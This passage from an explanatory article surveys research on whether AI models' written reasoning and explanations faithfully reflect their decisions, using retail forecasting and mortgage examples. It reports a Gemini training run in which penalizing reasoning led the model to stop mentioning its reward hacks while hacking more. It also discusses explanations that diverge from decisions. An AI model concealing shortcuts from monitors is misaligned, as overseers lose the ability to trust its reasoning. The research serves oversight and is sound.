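The tool made decisions more consistent with the structures, but not more accurate. Average accuracy hardly changed for grading (28% without the tool, 29% with it) and fell on the other three tasks, from 59% to 50% for fact-checking, from 49% to 28% for tables and from 40% to 30% for programs. This is probably because a model working alone can reach the right answer despite a faulty structure, whereas the tool carries every fault through to the result.

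In the washing powder forecast, code can multiply 1,000 by 1.25, so a planner who changes the increase from 25% to 15% will always get 1,150. But no such rule converts the reason "promotion" into 25%. The company could supply one, such as using the average increase from past promotions of the same product. The reason field would then determine the figure, and a planner who disliked the result could challenge the rule.

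### An edit can miss the conclusion

Written reasoning often repeats itself, so a change in one place may leave the old conclusion intact later in the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with agents handling log files, some of them locked. After the model finished reasoning, the researchers changed what the text said about a file's status and looked at the command that followed. With unlocked files, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 41 of the 42 cases where it had moved it before the edit, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in all 30.

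Replacing the whole reasoning shifted the probability of the agent's command roughly four times as much as changing a single fact in it. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but then concluded that a different file was the only unlocked one, and the agent acted on the conclusion. This shows how the command depends on the finished text, but not how the model arrived at its plan.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of navigation, also replaced the whole reasoning but kept the images and instructions the same, and the model's decisions changed. An engineer testing a long explanation should therefore edit the conclusion and every sentence that repeats the fact, or finding no effect will mean very little.

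### How many of the steps carry weight?

Text edits have another weakness. The altered word stays in the text that the model processes, so the model may adapt its answer to the edit even if it would normally have computed the answer some other way. Activation patching avoids this by leaving the text as it is and changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to its output. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, saves the activations from one run at the place where the model states a certain step, and inserts them at the same place in the other run. If the answer changes to the one that the inserted step implies, the step has a causal effect on the answer.

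Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this method on lookup puzzles with made-up words. To answer, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each intermediate result. They kept only the puzzles that the model solved in the required format.

| Change made | Answer switched as predicted (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
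| Activations at a random place | 11.3% |
| Activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

So about three quarters of the written steps affected the answer. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 54.8% overall, and it fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps matter, and they advise treating its results as upper bounds. The third row of the table gives some reason for caution, because patching the original fact switched only 83% of the answers, even though the answer certainly depends on that fact. Patching seems to miss some real effects, which may account for part of the difference between its results and those of text editing. The puzzles also largely force the model to work through the chain, whereas a forecasting model can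 reach 25% without writing anything down.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step without editing anything. They stop the model just before a step in its reasoning, let it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

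$V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences asking whether it had made an error. The first made no difference to the probability. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

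Steps that changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points were rare. In the test set for the main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its extended reasoning mode, they made up 1.8% of all steps. Other language models were poor at finding them from the text. Special training helped, mainly with wrong answers. When the trained models picked out the half-percent of steps that they rated most important, 55% to 60% of the picks were right for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% for solutions that ended in a correct one. (Whether people do better is a separate question.)

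Three quarters of the steps mattered in one study and fewer than 2% in the other, but the studies used different tasks and models and also tested different things. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane change a step's content and check whether the answer changes too. Du and colleagues measure whether writing the step changed the answer the model was already likely to give. If the model would write "promotion" and then 25% in every rerun, the word has an advantage of zero, even if changing it to "no promotion" would lower the forecast to 1,000. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it informative, because a step with no advantage doesn't help predict the answer.

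They also ran a test similar to the sales director's email. Qwen3-1.7B, this time in its reasoning mode, judged 100 stories about people's behaviour, with and without a hint about the verdict. The share of responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, so the hint had apparently determined most answers before the reasoning began.

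### Looking for concepts inside the model

Researchers can try to identify what activations represent instead of patching them. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers treat each feature as a concept. In a forecasting model, one feature might respond to discounts and another to requests from a manager.

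*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after written reasoning. The study used five models and four sets of questions, and included only cases where the two answers agreed. The overlap was generally high. The team then removed the shared concepts from the model's internal state and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

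The size of the overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a case study, some concepts that mattered for the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. So in the promotion example, finding an active "discount" concept inside the model wouldn't prove that the discount produced the 25%. The engineer would have to remove the concept and see whether the forecast changed. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

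Even good evidence from inside a model may not help people find mistakes by reading its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that looked for security flaws in code. They removed an internal signal linked to the reasoning step in which the model identifies a flaw. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random signals changed between 5 and 11. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the step has some causal role in the verdict.

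The team then asked three other language models to grade the reasoning as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict was right only 42% of the time, even though they could see the reference answer. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. All three accepted one analysis whose central claim about computer memory was wrong.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

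All these methods are hard to validate. To check whether a test can recognize a faithful explanation, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no gold standard exists when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown, and that current measures are proxies.

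Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful by changing the information stored in a model. They give one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should say no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good measure of faithfulness should score the faithful explanation higher, which random scoring would do half the time.

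They tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives each measure's lowest and highest results on the explanations it was designed for. CC-SHAP suits explanations written either before or after the answer, and its row shows the results for those written before.

| Measure | What it examines | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0% in every test |
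| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.5% to 7.7% |
| Early answering | Whether the answer changes when the reasoning stops early | 28.6% to 75.2% |
| Filler tokens | Whether it changes when dots replace the reasoning | 26.6% to 82.4% |
| Adding mistakes | Whether it changes when the reasoning contains an error | 40.5% to 59.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Whether it stays the same when the reasoning is reworded | 50.9% to 60.9% |
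| CC-SHAP | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 31.8% to 93.9% |

No measure was reliably better than chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with a statistically significant advantage in five of eight tests.

Counterfactual edits and simulatability, the two rows with the lowest results, are better than those results suggest. Both measures give only coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the filler-token measure to a yes-or-no score, its result on one task dropped from 82.4% to 0.8%.

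The known cases also have weaknesses. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. They then checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On one of the four tasks, involving capitals and other cities, the altered models did so less than half the time. Some of the failures on that task may therefore be due to flaws in the benchmark rather than in the measures.

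Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several measures of faithfulness with human annotators' labels for written reasoning from four models. One common measure removes the reasoning steps one at a time and rates the reasoning as more faithful the more the answer's probability shifts. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, it scored the faithful one higher only 34.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

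Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often fill in a missing step, so deleting one makes little difference. Deleting a step may matter more when the answer depends on a made-up argument.

A language model that simply read the reasoning agreed with the annotators far more often, ranking 78.2% of such pairs correctly, though only 67.9% when the answers were wrong. But the annotators had also judged the reasoning by reading it, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such judgments applies here. The language model may have matched the annotators' sense of what looks faithful. The step-removal measure also failed on a second set of examples, which the researchers built with hints instead of annotators. They caution that this set favours their explanation by design, because its faithful examples all come from problems the model could solve unaided.

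These results cast less doubt on findings about a model's behavior than on conclusions about whether its explanation is faithful. If the forecast stays at 1,250 in 30 runs without the promotion, that is a fact about behavior and doesn't depend on any measure of faithfulness. The same is true of Qwen3-235B's failure to follow edited traces. It is less certain what such facts show about the explanation. A model that follows an edited checklist can use a checklist, but it may have reached its first answer another way. If a model ignores the edit, it may have relied on the original text and then detected the contradiction.

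Scores that rank models or explanations by faithfulness deserve the least confidence, including some based on changed inputs. The counterfactual measure that scored 0% here inserts random words, so its failure doesn't discredit the more direct test of deleting the promotion. Unlike the simulatability measure, which scores single cases, the normalized simulatability gain averages over thousands, but it too lacks a check against known reasons. If a software supplier advertises a forecasting model whose explanations are "90% faithful", the retailer should ask which test produced the number and whether that test has ever picked out the faithful explanation when the answer was known.

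## Training on documented adjustments and explanations

A retailer that has kept a few years of its planners' forecast adjustments and the reasons for them can use these records to fine-tune a model. The retailer hopes the model will learn to adjust forecasts and explain the changes as the planners did.

### What a training example contains

For washing powder, an example might pair the information a planner had with the record the planner wrote:

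```json
{
  "input": {
    "product": "washing powder, 2 kg",
    "week": "2024-W48",
    "baseline_units": 1100,
    "calendar": "promotion, 30% off, week 48",
    "last_promotion": "2023-W48, sales 24% above baseline"
  },
  "target": {
    "reason": "promotion",
    "evidence": "promotion calendar, week 48",
    "adjustment_pct": 25,
    "final_units": 1375
  }
}
```

A fuller training target could also include the expected direction of the change and a confidence level, as the revision proposals in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* do.

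During fine-tuning, the model reads the input and then goes through the target token by token. At each step, the software checks what probability the model gave to the token in the planner's record. It then changes the model's parameters slightly so that this probability rises. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

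Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the target, $y_{<t}$ are the target tokens before it, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. A target token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and adds more the lower its probability was.

The order of the fields changes how this sum breaks down. For just the reason $r$ and the percentage $a$, the two versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason first}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

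$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{figure first}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$$

If the model gives "promotion" a probability of 0.9 and, after that word, gives 25 a probability of 0.5, its reason-first loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80.

In the figure-first version, the second term trains the model to find a reason for a figure that is already there. The reason-first version lets the model base the figure on the reason but doesn't force it to, because the model can still get the figure straight from the input.

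The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the words and numbers in the planner's record, not on how it arrived at them. Two models that each assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same loss, 0.80, even if one works out the increase from the discount and the other has memorized that washing powder gets 25%.

The reasons in the data are also the planners' reasons for their own adjustments. A model with the lowest possible loss would write the reason a planner would probably have written, regardless of what determined the model's own figure. Adding a loss term that checks the explanation against what determined that figure would require tests on the model itself. Some researchers now take their training targets from a model's own behaviour.

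### The promotion that always falls in week 48

Suppose every washing powder promotion in the training data fell in week 48. A model might learn to write "promotion" when the calendar lists one, or it might learn to write it whenever the week number is 48. Both rules would fit the records equally well.

| Case | Model that uses the calendar | Model that uses the week number |
|---|---|---|
| Week 48, promotion | 25%, "promotion" | 25%, "promotion" |
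| Week 30, no promotion | 0%, "none" | 0%, "none" |
| Week 30, promotion | 25%, "promotion" | 0%, "none" |
| Week 48, no promotion | 0%, "none" | 25%, "promotion" |

Only the first two cases occur in the training data, so the loss can't be used to tell the models apart. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't work either, because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and every promotion in that part would also fall in week 48.

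When marketing moves the promotion to week 30, the second model leaves the forecast at the baseline and the shop runs out of washing powder. This mistake is harder to catch than the opposite one in week 48, because without an adjustment there is no false claim for a planner to look up. In week 48, the reason recorded for the adjustment is a promotion that isn't on the calendar, and a simple check would reject it.

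The model could also learn the two fields separately, taking the reason from the calendar and the figure from the week number. It would then write "promotion" next to 0% for the promotion in week 30. A planner would probably notice that, but the record would look correct whenever a promotion fell in week 48.

The retailer can reduce the problem by adding examples of promotions from other weeks, and perhaps other products, and holding some back for testing. But this only removes the coincidence that someone thought of. If marketing always sends an email before a promotion, the model may learn to rely on the email instead. The trained model therefore needs the same counterfactual tests as an untrained one, and unusual cases such as the week 30 promotion are the most informative to include.

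### How good are the planners' records?

So far we have assumed that 25% was right. The loss treats whatever the planner entered as correct, so the model also learns planners' mistakes.

The best-known evidence on such adjustments comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual results at four supply-chain companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to a general bias towards optimism.

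*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners, gives more detail on what appears to be the same data. The companies were a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of household cleaning products, all based in Britain. On average, their forecasters adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts.

At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points, and more than a third of the upward adjustments moved the forecast in the wrong direction. In the article's example, the statistical forecast is 600 units, the forecaster raises it to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. A model trained on this record would learn to raise a forecast that was already too high.

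If these companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. But deleting all upward adjustments from the training data would be unwise, because the model would never see a forecast go up for a promotion. Dropping the smallest adjustments is safer. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters made many of these to show that they were doing their job, so any reasons attached to them are probably not worth learning.

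The retailer's records have a different flaw. Its forecasters often entered the amount of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand, instead of the sales they expected. This is apparently why their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. A model trained on these records would learn to overstate demand, and if it gave "promotion" as the reason, nobody reading the record would know that part of the increase was safety stock.

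An adjustment also only makes sense relative to its baseline. Some of the companies fitted their statistical methods to just six months of sales, so forecasters may have been correcting a poor baseline. If the washing powder retailer later buys a forecasting program that already accounts for promotions, a model trained on the old records will add another 25%.

In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for every adjustment, but none of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. The reasons forecasters gave could also be weak, because people readily find explanations for random movements in a sales graph. A forecaster might attribute a rise in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase, then attribute the lack of a rise the year before to high interest rates.

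### Checking old reasons against sales

A company can use actual sales to check whether an adjustment helped, but it is harder to check whether the reason for it was right. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a promotion in a rainy week when demand exceeds the forecast. The same error could arise because the forecaster underestimated the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain, or because the rain changed how customers responded to the promotion.

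Their system handles this by trying out other reasons after the event. A forecasting model first computes a baseline from past sales, and a language model rates each factor on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. It then turns the ratings into an adjustment. Suppose it rates the promotion as positive and the rain as strongly negative, and raises a baseline of 1,000 by 100 units, but actual sales are 1,400:

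1. The language model sees that sales were 400 above the baseline and proposes four other sets of ratings, for instance with a strongly positive promotion and mildly negative rain.
2. It turns each set, including the original, into an adjustment.
3. The system keeps the set whose adjustment comes closest to 400, provided that it beats making no adjustment.
4. For later forecasts, the system retrieves similar stored cases and adds them to the prompt.

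On daily retail sales with promotions, the average error was 1,197, compared with 1,311 for the baseline model, which saw only past sales. Cases that had gone through this check also improved forecasts more reliably than the original decisions did. The study used the cases as examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence for cleaning a retailer's training data this way.

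The check selects reasons that lead to a good number. Kwon and colleagues state that it does not show that the chosen ratings faithfully reflect the factors' effects. If the extra 400 sales came because a competitor ran out of stock, the system might still store "promotion, strongly positive", and a model trained on that case would overestimate the effect of the next promotion.

### LEXMA: explanations written by another model

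When people haven't recorded their reasons, developers can have a language model write them. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) did this for mortgage applications in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*. Their method, LEXMA, trains a fairly small model, Qwen3-4B, to approve or deny an application and to explain the decision to either a loan officer or the applicant.

The data are public records of US mortgage applications from 2024, with 41 facts about each one, such as income, loan amount and property value. They include the lender's decision, and lenders approved about 75% of the applications. For training, the researchers balanced approvals and denials. Training had three stages:

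1. **Imitation (30,000 cases).** GPT-5 wrote an explanation and a decision for each case. If its decision differed from the lender's, the researchers asked it to diagnose its likely mistake and answer again. Qwen3-4B then learned to reproduce the results, using the kind of loss described above.
2. **Correctness (15,000 cases).** The model made several attempts at each case and received a reward of 1 for every attempt that matched the lender's decision and 0 for the others.
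3. **Tone (1,000 cases).** The model received rewards for messages to applicants that were easy to read and polite.

The explanations from second attempts in stage 1 are somewhat suspect. There are only two possible decisions, so telling a model that "deny" was wrong reveals that the answer is "approve", and the model then writes an explanation to justify that answer. This was probably common, since GPT-5 disagreed with the lender on 36% of the test applications when it wrote for loan officers. The explanation may still be sensible, but it doesn't give the lender's reason or the reason for GPT-5's first decision.

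Stage 2 uses a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same case. The advantage of attempt $j$ is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

If five of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.625. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.375 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.625. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

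In every attempt, the model writes its reasoning, then the explanation, then the decision. The advantage applies to the whole attempt. Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding correct decisions therefore favours explanations that support those decisions, and that the explanation "directly drives the decision".

The order allows the explanation to influence the decision but doesn't show that it did, because the model may have already decided in its written reasoning. An explanation that contributed nothing still receives the full 0.375 if the decision is right.

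This could matter a great deal in lending. The researchers removed the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but their sample application still lists the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which is 10%. If the model learned to deny applications partly on that basis and wrote "insufficient income" as the reason, it would receive the same reward as for an honest explanation whenever the lender had also denied the loan. A simple test would be to change the 10% to 60% and run the model again.

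### More accurate than what?

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions with the lenders', using F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's approvals that the lender had also approved, and recall is the share of the lender's approvals that the model found. These are the results with the prompt for loan officers:

| System | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.922 | 88.1% |
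| XGBoost | 0.917 | 87.5% |
| LEXMA | 0.897 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after stage 1 only | 0.825 | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 63.9% |
| Untuned Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 62.7% |

The rise from 0.723 to 0.897 is large, but the starting point was poor. A program that approved every application would have an accuracy of about 75% and an F1 of about 0.86, well above both untuned language models. LEXMA's F1 is about 0.04 higher than that program's. The two best systems, which combine many small decision trees, are more accurate than LEXMA, though they don't write explanations.

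LEXMA stores what it learns in stages 2 and 3 in two adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to the model. It uses only the correctness adapter for loan officers and both adapters for applicants. The researchers froze the correctness adapter during stage 3 so that tone training would change the style but not the decisions, and they report that this worked. With the applicant prompt, F1 was 0.893 both before and after tone training, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%.

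The same results show a bigger change in the decisions. Precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830, while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967. Assuming that lenders approved 75% of the test applications, these figures give the share that the model approved:

$$\text{share approved} = \frac{\text{recall} \times 0.75}{\text{precision}}$$

This was 74% before tone training and 87% after. Among applications that the lender had denied, the share that the model approved rose from 30% to 59%. F1 did not show this because the two changes cancelled out.

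The version for loan officers also approves about 74%. At least 13 in 100 applicants would therefore receive a friendly approval letter while the loan officer's note on the same application recommended denial. One possible cause is that good news is easier to phrase simply and politely, so the rewards for tone also favoured approvals.

### What the loan officers and consumers rated

Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, compared the messages of the untuned and the trained model on ten applications each. They preferred the trained model's message in 24 of the 30 comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average rating was higher for:

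- focus on the relevant risks (4.4 against 3.4);
- fit between the explanation and the decision (3.9 against 2.2);
- how well it conveyed why the model had decided as it did (3.6 against 2.4).

For the messages to applicants, 110 people recruited online made the comparisons. The researchers excluded two who had answered too quickly. In the remaining 536 comparisons, participants preferred the trained model's messages 418 times (78%). They also rated its messages higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction (4.4, up from 3.7) and trustworthiness (4.1, up from 3.7).

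Some of this preference may be for the decisions rather than the explanations. The untuned model disagreed with the lender on more than a third of the applications, and an experienced loan officer would probably mark down an explanation for a bad decision. By the same calculation as above, the untuned model approved only 58% of applications with the prompt for applicants, while the trained model approved 87%. If the sample resembled the test data, the trained model's messages more often contained good news, which people tend to find more satisfying. Rating only pairs in which both models reached the same decision would remove this problem, but the published averages combine all pairs.

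The evaluation measured accuracy, readability, politeness and people's opinions, but not faithfulness. The wording of one expert scale comes close to faithfulness, but a loan officer can't tell from reading a message why the model made its decision.

In the paper's showcase example, an applicant with an income of $42,000 applied for a $205,000 loan to refinance a house. The untuned model approved the application. The trained model denied it, as the lender had, and explained that the income couldn't support the loan under the usual guidelines on ability to repay and debt-to-income ratio. A loan officer can check the $42,000 against the application, but the field for the ratio contains only "not applicable". The study didn't compare the model's reasons with those of the lenders, so the example shows agreement only on the decision.

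The next step would be to edit the finished explanation, for example by changing "income cannot support the loan" to "income is sufficient", and have the trained model write only the decision. In earlier experiments like this, models often kept the same decision after such edits, even when the prompt contained an explicit rule for the decision. LEXMA's training might have made the model more responsive to edits, and the test would take few resources to run.

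### An explanation that arrives after the decision

LEXMA always puts the explanation first. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) compared four arrangements for a model that screens text, image and audio messages to and from other AI systems. The model labels each message as passed or failed in one of four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy violations, and prompt injection (text that tries to make an AI system disregard its rules).

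Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning and the explanations for the training data. It also proposed corrections to the original labels, and the team changed about a fifth of the labels for text and images on this basis, after checking samples by hand. The team then trained a separate adapter for each format and category. The table shows the F1 score for detecting messages that should fail, as a percentage:

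| Output format | Toxicity | Sexism | Privacy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 83.9 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning, then label | 80.0 | 87.2 | 60.5 | 93.6 |
| Label, then explanation | 81.2 | 90.7 | 65.1 | 94.5 |
| Reasoning, label, explanation | 80.2 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 |

Writing the reasoning before the label lowered the score in all four categories compared with writing the label alone. After reading some of the outputs, Avinash and colleagues suspect that the model "overthinks" and reaches speculative conclusions. Reasoning first helps a lot with arithmetic, but it doesn't always improve accuracy.

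Putting the label before the explanation worked best on sexism, which the researchers attribute to the model having to articulate a justification. But when the model is run, it writes the explanation after the label, so the explanation can't affect the label. Any benefit would have to come from training, where learning to write explanations may change how the model processes a message. The format also beat the label alone by only about one point.

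The system acts as soon as the label appears. For text, the label takes a median of 65 milliseconds, while the full response takes 653. The software may therefore block a message more than half a second before the explanation is complete. The explanation is then sent to several places, including a log for auditors, who should read it as a comment the model wrote after the software had acted on the decision.

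Some of the training explanations had even less to do with their input. The team made the audio examples by having software read the text examples aloud, in tones from happy to angry, and reused the explanations from the text. The explanation for an angry recording therefore came from a model that had not been given the audio, although the team said it used audio to capture things like tone of voice.

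Avinash and colleagues report accuracy and speed for these formats. They recommend the explanations for audits and building users' trust, but they report no test of whether the explanations are faithful.

### Penalties that change only the wording

Developers can also reward or penalize the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose the retailer doesn't want the sales director's emails to influence forecasts, and penalizes the model whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the emails, or by following them without mentioning them. A score based only on the text doesn't distinguish between the two.

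*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also covered the model's written reasoning by mistake. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

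According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and didn't feed into any production model, and one run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But in a comparable run Google looked at, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

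The retailer could instead score the forecast itself by running the model with and without the email and penalizing any difference between the two forecasts, whatever the reasoning contains. This requires an extra run per example and works only for influences the retailer already knows about.

### What the records are still good for

Even with these limits, one good reason for a retailer to train on documented adjustments is consistent wording. A model without this training may write "promotion", "promo uplift" and "expected campaign effect" for the same thing, while a trained one learns the planners' own terms. A planner with four hundred records a week can then sort them by reason and review all the promotions together. A schema with a fixed list of reasons would also standardize the wording, but the model wouldn't learn from it which cases the planners file under "promotion" and which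 under "seasonal demand".

The records can also teach the model to make claims that someone can check. "Promotion calendar, week 48" takes seconds to verify, and software can automate the check, whereas nobody can verify "favourable market conditions". This depends on the planners having written checkable reasons, so the retailer should leave out records with vague reasons or none, even if the adjustment turned out well.

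Training on documented adjustments and explanations gives an auditor past cases to compare with the model's output. Suppose the model adds 25% for a 10% discount, and the training data contain fourteen promotions with similar discounts, for which planners added between 5% and 12%. The auditor can see that the model has departed from past practice without knowing anything about its internals. The auditor can also compare how often the model and the planners give each reason. If planners gave "promotion" as the reason for 40% of their adjustments and the model does so for 70%, then either the retailer is running more promotions or the model is overusing that reason.

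The comparison can also reveal flaws in the training data. If planners added exactly 25% in every week 48, regardless of the discount, that habit is a likely source of the model's figure. The auditor could run the model on a promotion in week 30 to test whether it learned anything more than the date.

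## Training models to report their own behaviour

Two retailers could give the same washing powder record to different models and get the same answer, 1,250 units because of a "promotion". If engineers at each company then deleted the promotion and the sales director's email in turn, they might find this:

| | Full input | Promotion deleted | Email deleted | Reason the model should learn to give |
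|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | Promotion |
| Model B | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,000 | Sales director's email |

A planner's note for that week would contain one reason, which couldn't be right for both models. More careful notes wouldn't help, because the last column depends on how each model responds when its input changes. Several research groups therefore measure a model's behaviour and use the measurements as training targets instead of reasons people wrote.

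Models differ a good deal in how they respond to the same change in a prompt. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested how two models of about the same size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, responded when a hint was removed from a multiple-choice question. The correct description of the response was the same for both models in only 53% of cases. Measurements of one model were still of some use for training the other. Qwen described its own behaviour correctly 69% of the time after training on Llama's measurements, compared with 88% after training on its own.

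### Naming the word that mattered

The simplest version of the idea comes from Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. For a task such as judging the sentiment of social media posts, it works like this:

1. The model reads "I hate waking up early" and labels it negative.
2. Software replaces each word in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measures how far the probability of "negative" falls. (Masking a word preserves the grammar better than deleting it.)
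3. The word with the largest fall becomes the training target.
4. The model learns to give that word when asked which one mattered most.
5. For new posts, the trained model picks a label and names a word. It then labels the post again in a separate session, with that word masked. If the label changes, the explanation counts as faithful.

The influence of word $w$ in text $x$ is

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

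where $\hat{y}$ is the label the model chose and $x_{-w}$ is the text with $w$ masked. If masking "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, its influence is 0.55. If masking "early" lowers it only to 0.90, the target is "hate".

Doi and colleagues also trained models to write out the post with the word masked (redaction), or with the word replaced so that the label would change (counterfactual). The table shows the share of faithful explanations for the larger of their two models, which has 13 billion parameters, on sentiment:

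| Style | Before training | Trained on explanations | Trained only on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (naming the word) | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.141 |
| Redaction | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 | 0.595 | 0.270 |

Training on correct labels raised the model's accuracy from 71% to 90% but didn't make its explanations more faithful. On other tasks it occasionally helped a little.

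Across two models, three tasks and three explanation styles, training on explanations raised 15 of the 18 scores and lowered the other three. The 13B model got worse at redaction (0.317 to 0.306) and counterfactuals (0.243 to 0.192) on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 7B model got worse at naming the decisive word in news headlines (0.248 to 0.199).

The scores are low partly because masking one word often isn't enough to change a label. In a sample of 1,000 posts, masking the word measured as most influential changed the 13B model's label only 30% of the time. A model can therefore name the most influential word and still fail the test. The score could also rise without the model's reports improving, if training made the labels easier to flip whichever word was masked. Masking a random word before and after training would show whether that had happened.

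Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. Models trained only to name words also got better at redacting and rewriting posts. After training on sentiment, the 13B model's attribution score rose by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines, where it named words such as "Iraq" and "Google" instead of "hate". The other two styles transferred poorly to new tasks. Both models are small and are based on Llama 2, from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how much current models would improve.

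### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

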